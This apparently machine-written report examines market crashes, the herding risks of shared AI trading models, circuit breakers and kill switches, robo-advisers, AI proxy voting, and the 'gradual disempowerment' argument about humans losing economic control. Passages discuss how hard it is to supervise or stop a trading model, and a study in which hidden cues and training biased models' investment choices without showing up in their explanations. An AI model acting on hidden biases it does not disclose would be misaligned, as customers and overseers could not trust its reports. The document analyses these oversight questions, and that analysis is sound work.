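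At 2:45:28 p.m. the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning level. The exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. futures were nearly back to their level before the fall.

Many individual shares fell further while futures recovered. Market-making programs have limits that stop them when prices move too far, and many stopped together. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price falls to a set level, then met almost no buyers. Some shares traded for a cent. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier levels. Exchanges later canceled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, but they used a 60 percent cutoff,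 so someone who had sold a share for half its earlier price had to accept the loss.

Economists still disagree about how much the sale program mattered. In a study that Kirilenko and colleagues summarize, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were limit orders, which wait for a buyer, so the selling was less reckless than the official account suggests. They argue that arbitrage between the futures and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, much as it did in 1987.

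In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, and said he had contributed to the crash. Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. On the day of the crash his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the market, priced slightly too high to be filled, but he turned it off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The orders may have helped scare buyers away, but they are unlikely to have caused the crash alone.

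### Two later shocks

On October 15, 2014, the yield on the ten-year US government bond fell by 16 basis points and went back up between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Bond prices had already risen that morning after weak retail sales figures, but no news explained the sudden move. In a joint report the next year, staff from five US agencies found that firms trading their own money at high speed did more than half of the trading. These firms kept their spreads narrow but offered to trade much smaller amounts, while the banks that deal in bonds widened their spreads or briefly stopped quoting. The staff could not attribute the move to any one cause.

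On August 5, 2024, Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4 percent, its worst day since 1987, and the next day it rose 10.2 percent. The Bank of Japan had just raised interest rates, and a weak US jobs report had made investors fear a recession. Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest to buy other assets. If someone borrows 150 million yen, worth $1 million at 150 yen to the dollar, and the dollar then falls to 143 yen, repaying the loan costs about $1.05 million. As the yen rose, investors sold assets to repay such loans, and funds that limit their holdings when markets become volatile sold too.

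That day the VIX, which uses option prices to estimate how much volatility investors expect, briefly passed 65, a level it had reached only in the worst crises. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements traced much of the jump to market makers quoting wider spreads in thin early trading, not to a rush of option purchases. A fund whose program sells when the VIX rises would have been responding partly to those wider spreads.

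No official report appears to have found that AI traders caused or worsened a crash in 2025 or 2026. On April 7, 2025, US share prices jumped within minutes on a false report that the White House was considering a pause in new tariffs, then fell back when the White House denied it. Language-model traders might act together in such an event, but people and older news-reading programs also react to headlines, and nobody has shown that AI traders caused the swing. A small episode involving AI traders could also have gone unnoticed, since trading records don't identify models.

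### One firm's faulty program

Knight Capital, a large US market maker, lost money because of a fault in its own systems, not because traders acted alike. On August 1, 2012, the firm introduced new trading software but failed to copy it to one of eight servers. Orders meant for the new software activated an old, unused function on that server, which kept sending out orders without recording that customers' requests had already been filled.

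The SEC later found that Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost more than $460 million. The prices of some of the 154 affected stocks moved sharply, but the market as a whole kept working because other firms, which had no reason to make the same mistake, were willing to trade against Knight.

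### What AI traders would add

| Episode | What the traders had in common | How long it lasted | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | a selling rule | four trading days of decline, then wild swings | shareholders, especially those who sold at the bottom |
| August 2007 | holdings, bought with borrowed money | about a week | hedge funds and their clients |
| May 2010 | speed, and limits on how much they would hold | 36 minutes | people whose orders filled at very low prices |
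| October 2014 | speed, and smaller offers when prices moved | 12 minutes | traders who bought bonds near the peak |
| August 2024 | borrowed yen and volatility limits | two days for the sharpest moves | investors who had to sell |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | nothing, since one firm was at fault | 45 minutes | Knight |

AI traders could share any of these features. Customers whose agents run on the same model might end up with the same shares, as the funds did in 2007, or give their agents the same selling rules. The agents could also make the same judgment. Suppose 50 firms hold different portfolios and each uses an agent to read central bank statements. If all the agents misread the same sentence, all 50 firms may sell bonds in the same minute. Regulators comparing the firms' holdings or written rules beforehand would have found nothing alarming.

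Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices could cause such a misreading, turning a trading model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". He compares this to an experiment in which researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but an image-recognition program then labeled it a gibbon with great confidence. Anyone can check the photograph, but Hall says a person watching a trading model would find it very hard to know whether it had made an error or noticed something important. If many firms ran the same model, their signals could change at the same time.

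A faulty update to a shared model could also spread a mistake like Knight's to hundreds of firms on the same day, leaving fewer firms with working programs to take the other side of their trades.

Hall expects money to flow to the best-performing trading models until people can no longer compete with them. He expects profits per trade to shrink as a result, and firms to borrow more to keep up their returns. He compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a fund run partly by Nobel prize winners that nearly collapsed in 1998. He presents this prediction as his intuition and accepts that AI traders might turn out to be as varied as people.

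AI traders could also make crashes shorter. The Presidential Task Force noted that investors who buy shares because they are cheap need time to study the facts before they commit money, and in 1987 they did not have that time. A capable model could value a company in minutes. But the fast traders of 2010 had information about prices and still kept firm limits on how much they would hold. An AI trader whose owner set a similar limit would stop buying at the same point, however cheap the shares looked.

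### Halts and price bands

The Presidential Task Force recommended circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices fall too far. A rough test of the idea had come on October 20, 1987, when the Chicago exchange closed its futures market for 50 minutes. The Dow rose 125 points during the closure because most portfolio insurers could no longer sell, then lost almost 100 of those points in the half hour after futures reopened. The selling did not end until companies bought back their own shares.

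In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index reached the 7 percent threshold on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell as the index neared the threshold. The halts didn't prevent losses, and on March 16 the index closed 12 percent down.

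On January 4, 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early that day. On January 7, it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening and reached the 7 percent limit almost immediately after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

When the market is already down 4 percent, an investor who wants to sell may decide to do so immediately, because the market could soon close and leave them holding the shares overnight. Each such sale brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed in a theoretical model that a halt can increase volatility in this way and make prices more likely to reach the threshold. China's rule left only two percentage points between the pause and the closure,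 compared with 13 in the United States. But Chinese investors were also nervous for other reasons that week, so the rule was probably not the only cause.

AI traders could strengthen the magnet effect, since a program can continuously estimate the chance of a halt and sell earlier than a person would. AI traders might also make halts less useful. A pause helps if somebody uses it to find new information or new money, as companies did in 1987. Fifteen minutes gives a language model plenty of time to reconsider, but copies of one model that had all decided to sell might return with the same order. Buyers would then have to be people or traders using different models.

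After the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges first agreed on a trial rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The current rule bars trades at prices more than a set percentage above or below a share's recent average. The limit is 5 percent either way for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses. The current rule would have prevented nearly all the one-cent trades in the 2010 crash.

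Price bands can cause trouble when prices depend on one another. On August 24, 2015, after Chinese shares fell sharply, US exchanges recorded 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Market makers can price a fund only from the prices of the shares in it. When some of those shares were not trading, market makers quoted the funds cautiously or not at all, and several funds fell far more than the shares they held. Those funds then hit their own bands, which caused more pauses.

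### Stopping a faulty model

A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that use algorithmic trading to have one. Knight's losses show why it is needed. Its staff had no clear procedure for stopping the orders and spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the fault. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers send faulty orders too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so if the losses built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

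Regulators are now considering the same tool for AI. Hall argued in 2024 that trading models need built-in loss limits and a person with a kill switch, and that the manager should be as responsible for the model as for a human trading desk. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reported in July 2026 that the Bank was looking into the idea. The Bank has not made it a rule, and Constantin notes that Breeden proposed no specific measures in her speech that June.

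A kill switch is easiest to use when the fault is obvious, as it was at Knight. When a model suddenly sells bonds, the person in charge faces the problem Hall describes and has perhaps a minute to decide whether to stop it. If the model was right, stopping it leaves the firm holding bonds that are about to fall. Firms could set the trigger in advance, such as at a certain loss or number of orders, but then firms with similar triggers might stop at the same time.

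In 2010, each market maker's automatic stop protected its owner, but together the stops removed the buyers for individual shares. A shutoff switch at a company that supplies an AI model would be more extreme, because it would cut off every customer at once, including those whose agents were supplying liquidity. A stop also leaves a program's existing positions in place, and someone must manage them in a market that has just lost some of its traders.

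Slowing a model down may be safer than turning it off. A firm could stop it from opening new positions but let it close existing ones, or cap surges in its trading, which worked well in Kohli's simulation.

These controls also work one firm or customer at a time. Since 2010 the SEC has required US brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a customer's limit or are clearly mistakes. If 100,000 customers' agents each sold $2,000 of the same fund, every order would pass the check, though the sales would total $200 million.

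## What is left for people to decide

Loss limits and kill switches can protect a market from a faulty program, but they don't settle how much control people keep over their own money and the companies they own. That control has at least four parts, and each comes with a question that evidence could answer:

- **Choosing investments.** Can people decide what to own and how much risk to take?
- **Understanding and undoing.** Can people find out why an agent made a trade, and reverse it?
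- **Influence as an owner.** Do people's shareholdings affect how companies are run?
- **Prices that people helped to set.** When companies invest, do they respond to prices that contain what people know and want?

### Choosing investments

The best evidence on handing over investment choices comes from robo-advisers, which are programs that ask customers about their goals and risk tolerance, then build and maintain a portfolio for them.

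In 2015 a large US robo-adviser cut its minimum account from $5,000 to $500. In *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management* (2022), Reher and Sokolinski found that participation rose by 110 percent among middle-class households and did not change among richer and poorer ones. According to The Brandes Center's *Robo Advisors*, the newcomers were half as wealthy as existing customers and earned $40,000 a year less. In the final version of the study, *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (2024), Reher and Sokolinski estimated that the newcomers became moderately better off, and that middle-aged customers gained three times as much as millennials.

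Even a $500 minimum did not bring in the poor. Reuter (2022), discussing the study, added that most middle-class households have no robo-adviser in their workplace retirement plans, so they benefit only in their much smaller taxable accounts.

People who already invest for themselves also seem to gain. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied such investors after they joined a large US service run by Vanguard. Their portfolios shifted toward index funds, their fees fell, and they earned more for the risk they took. An early presentation of the research, *Who Benefits from Robo advising*, lists clients with little experience among those who gained most. Vanguard also gave customers human contact, so the program may not account for all of these gains. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, similarly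 found that customers of another robo-adviser who had held too few different shares ended up with less volatile portfolios and better returns.

These customers gave up picking funds and shares, but they still decided how much to save, how much risk to take and whether to stay. Their gains came largely from diversification and low fees, so they are little evidence of how people would fare with agents that trade individual shares every day, like those that Robinhood customers can now connect to their accounts.

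### Understanding and undoing what an agent does

An AI adviser's explanation may not reveal why it recommended something. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had language models choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock paid $10 three times out of four, earning $5 on average, and a bad stock paid $10 once in four, losing $5 on average. The models had to judge from past payouts which kind they faced. An investor who cares only about the average should buy the stock when the chance that it is good exceeds 80 percent, because at 80 percent its average payout equals the bond's (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3).

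Before each choice, the models saw an unrelated picture and described what it brought to mind. Although the instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment, cheerful pictures made the models choose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often than gloomy ones did. Their estimates of the chance that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct figure.

A customer who asked such a model about the stock's prospects would have received a sound answer without learning why the model bought it. The customer could catch the fault by comparing the choice with the estimate, since a model that puts the chance at 60 percent and buys anyway is not following its own forecast, but few people would know to do this. Training also affected the models' choices in ways a customer can't see. Zheng gave two copies of one model extra training on invented restaurant reviews,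 and the copy that got the favorable reviews chose the stock 51 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the other.

The pictures had less effect on GPT-5 models than on older ones, so the problem may be shrinking. If it persists, Zheng expects the distortions to cancel out when each customer's context differs, but not when many customers share an interface. A brokerage app that showed the same picture to a million users could bias all their agents in the same direction.

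Zheng tested models but not the people who might follow them. The best evidence on people is Anthropic's bargaining experiment, in which employees with the weaker agent mostly did not notice.

A customer can disconnect an AI agent at any time, but that stops only future trades, and reversing past ones costs money. Suppose an agent buys $10,000 of a share with a 0.5 percent bid-ask spread. Selling the shares a minute later would cost the customer about $50 even if the market hadn't moved. If the customer notices the trade a month later, after the share has fallen 10 percent, the total loss is about $1,050.

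### Voting as an owner

Long before AI, most savers gave up their votes by owning shares through funds, whose managers vote on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Large index funds now let some customers choose how the manager votes their portion. But Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), who work for a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, report in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* that most customers either don't sign up or choose the manager's own policy.

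Fund managers have relied on proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis, to research proposals and recommend how to vote. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm told staff that it would stop using them for US companies and rely on an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ (Saini, 2026, *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*). The tool analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. It also gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026).

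J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a smaller role for AI. It helps to assess filings and summarize research, while specialists and investment staff decide the votes under the firm's guidelines. Since April 1, 2026, the firm has used outside advisers' research in the US only when it has a conflict of interest or a rule requires it.

In 2025 the firm voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide and opposed management on about 10.5 percent of them. Its voting team had 31 people, so an even split would have given each about 3,200 proposals, or some 540 hours of work at ten minutes per proposal. Portfolio managers do some of this work, but anyone with ten minutes for a proposal depends heavily on what the summary includes. The firm's voting figures do not show how often people depart from the tool's advice, which would be the most useful statistic.

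Savers in JPMorgan's funds had no vote before this change, which replaced one intermediary with another. If every manager builds its own tool, votes could become more varied than when two advisers influenced so many of them, or more alike if the tools run on the same few models.

Voting results have not changed much so far. Stewart (2026), in *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, found that 50 large US asset managers supported management's proposals 95.0 percent of the time in 2024 and 95.6 percent in 2025. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* describes the year to June 2026, the first after JPMorgan's announcement, as much less eventful than expected for governance and sustainability proposals.

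Political pressure has done more than AI to break up large blocks of votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each split their voting staff into two teams for 2026, although Crozier and colleagues find that a firm's two teams often still vote the same way.

Individuals who own shares directly can vote, but many don't. Exxon lets its individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board, which they can override at any meeting. An AI agent could instead read each proposal and vote according to the shareholder's stated views, which might give small shareholders more influence than they have now. But few people have shown interest in choosing a fund's voting policy, which suggests that many would accept whatever default they were offered.

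### Prices that guide companies

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites a 2012 review by Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein for the finding that prices affect decisions in the real economy. For example, a lender may charge more after a borrower's shares fall, and a board may drop an acquisition that investors dislike.

A price can improve a manager's decision only if it contains information the manager doesn't already have. Managers know their own accounts, so they learn little from a price that moves because AI traders have reread those accounts. They could learn more from a price that reflected what customers, suppliers or rivals had noticed. In Shimao's simulated markets, observers with strong analysis of their own learned less from prices, and managers are in that position with their own business. AI traders could still help managers, though,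 if they connect facts from hundreds of other companies that no manager has time to follow.

A wrong price can also pull a company's value toward it. In Meng and Chen's model, a company's value moves toward its price each period by an estimated 28% of the gap between them. If a company is worth 100 and a shared AI error pushes its price to 90, its value falls by 28% of the 10-point gap, to 97.2, as credit becomes more expensive and the company cuts investment. AI systems that later train on those lower figures may treat them as evidence that the lower price was right. The estimate is rough because a company's value can also follow its price when investors spot bad news early, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that their method can't separate the two effects.

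Even if programs made every trade, people would influence prices as customers, but only while they had money to spend. A program that values a coffee chain, for example, has to forecast how much coffee people will buy.

### The argument that people lose influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the possibility that people will not have that money. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies mostly serve people because they need people. Consumers do about 70 percent of the spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of its income.

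If AI does most work more cheaply, less income goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that has people check every investment decision falls behind competitors that let AI decide faster. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the switch to machines harder to avoid. Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money, but then people would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

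Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich or become richer, through ownership or government payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, they can't afford necessities. Financial markets are part of both outcomes because AI could make a growing share of investment decisions, and markets might become too fast and complex for people to take part in.

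This argument is about incentives, and its own figures don't show the process under way. They show that the share of US income going to labor has been remarkably stable for over a century. The competitive pressure is easier to doubt in finance than elsewhere, since few regulated UK firms have let AI agents act freely. Their caution could fade as models improve, though. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

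Speed is a weaker part of the argument. Markets have been too fast for people to follow for nearly two decades, and someone who buys an index fund once a month doesn't need to follow them. It matters more who owns the shares and who sets the goals of the programs that trade them.

### Can human judgement come back?

People might not mind handing market decisions to AI if they could take them back, but Meng and Chen argue that this could become harder the longer they rely on AI. In their model, investment firms choose between AI and their own analysts. Fund managers dislike acting differently from their peers, because a manager who fails alone is more likely to be dismissed. Analysts who rely on AI also get worse at making their own judgments.

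A hypothetical example shows how a market could get stuck. Suppose a firm's own analysis earns 5 percent a year and AI earns 4 percent, but the manager would give up 1.5 percentage points a year to avoid the career risk of differing from other managers. The manager switches to AI. After ten years of neglect, the firm's analysts could earn only 3 percent. Even if clients then stop punishing managers who differ, the firm doesn't switch back, because AI still earns more.

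Meng and Chen prove that this trap can't arise in models like theirs if people's skills stay constant. In their simulation, the market took about 8 years to move toward AI and more than 15 to move back. Adoption rose from 10 percent of firms to about 40 percent, well short of a full takeover.

The result depends on how skills decay. In Meng and Chen's main rule, an analyst's errors keep growing for as long as the analyst relies on AI at all. But they derive this rule from a more basic formula that has a floor. In that formula, some of an analyst's skill fades each period and practice restores some. Suppose an analyst's skill, measured by the precision of forecasts, is 100. A tenth fades each year, and full-time practice adds back 10, so the level holds steady. If the analyst hands half the work to AI, practice adds only 5:

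| Year | Half the work goes to AI | Full practice resumes from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 95 | 55 |
| 7 | 74 | 76 |
| Eventually | 50 | 100 |

Skill settles at 50 and returns as fast as it faded, and only an analyst who stops practicing altogether loses all of it. An analyst who is out of practice can recover in a few years. The more serious danger may be the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which firms stop training people, because a firm that has hired no analysts for two decades has nobody to retrain.

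### What the fund holdings show

Meng and Chen tested their model with the quarterly reports that large US investment managers file with the SEC. They scored the similarity of every pair of portfolios from 0 (no shares in common) to 1 (identical proportions). The average score rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022, which they call the period after AI.

This is evidence that portfolios became slightly more alike, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's judgement got worse. The later period also ended a month after ChatGPT came out, so it provides almost no evidence about language models.

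Portfolios can become more alike without any trading. Two managers who each hold half their money in the same company and the other half in different ones have a similarity of 0.5. If the shared company's price doubles and the others don't move, their similarity rises to 0.8. Many US managers hold the same few giant technology companies, whose prices rose sharply in these years, and index investing grew too. Meng and Chen ran further checks that control for index investing and exclude the largest companies, but their main comparison does neither.

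They also looked for a causal effect of AI, using a method whose first step should predict each manager's use of AI from something outside the manager's control. The first step they report appears instead to predict how similar a manager's portfolio is to others, partly from the average similarity of everyone else's portfolios. A strong result in that step is therefore no evidence about AI.

The number of company filings that mention AI rose along with portfolio similarity, with a correlation of 0.55. Two trends that both rise over a decade will often look related even when they are not. If the correlation uses one observation a year, it is also weaker evidence than Meng and Chen report, because ten pairs of unrelated data points would show a correlation at least that strong roughly one time in ten.

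The estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger has the same foundations, and it assumes that 70 percent of institutions use AI, a number inferred from the trend in similarity. The model describes a possible trap, and the holdings data neither confirm nor rule it out.

### The case for leaving trading to machines

The opposing case is that trading is a poor measure of economic freedom. Nearly nine in ten Indians who traded derivatives lost money, and the American investors who handed their choices to a low-cost adviser did better than before. Someone who stops trading keeps their investments and gives up an activity that usually costs money.

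Ownership also doesn't depend on who does the trading, so a company's shareholders would still receive its dividends if programs made every trade in its shares. Prices could be at least as informative as before, and someone who owns the whole market through a fund would share in the profits of companies that use AI well.

This is most reassuring for people who already own a lot. At a return of 5 percent a year, it takes $800,000 of investments to replace a wage of $40,000, and a $500 account earns $25. Cheaper delegation gives more people access to the market, but the robo-adviser study found that this access did not extend to the poor. If AI reduces wages, savers with small accounts will be hurt even if they lose nothing to trading programs. Their losses will depend on jobs, taxes and who owns the shares, and hardly at all on who trades them.

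### Facts that would decide between the two

The pessimistic and optimistic accounts make different predictions, and most of the records needed to test them exist:

| What to measure | What the optimists expect | What the pessimists expect |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecasts when AI tools go down | Accuracy recovers within weeks | Accuracy stays low, and is lower at firms that adopted AI earlier |
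| Firms that keep people in charge of investment | They keep their clients | They lose clients to firms that don't |
| Fund votes that depart from an AI recommendation | People often overrule the tool | People almost never do |
| Customers who change or stop their agents | They do so after poor results | They rarely look |
| Shares owned by households with low wealth | Ownership spreads as fees fall | It stays concentrated while labor's share of income falls |

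Outages and bans of AI tools are the most promising way to test whether analysts have lost skill or only stopped paying attention. Researchers used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study how people there processed financial information. Meng and Chen suggest using such episodes to measure how quickly human forecasts recover. A fast recovery would mean inattention, while a slow one would point to lost skill.

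Brokers know how often customers overrule their AI agents, and fund managers could record each shareholder vote beside the recommendation that preceded it. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for the whole economy, including the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Regulators could begin with investment firms, which in Europe already have to report which person or algorithm was behind each trade. If firms also reported whether a person could have refused each trade, and how often anyone did, regulators could measure human control.
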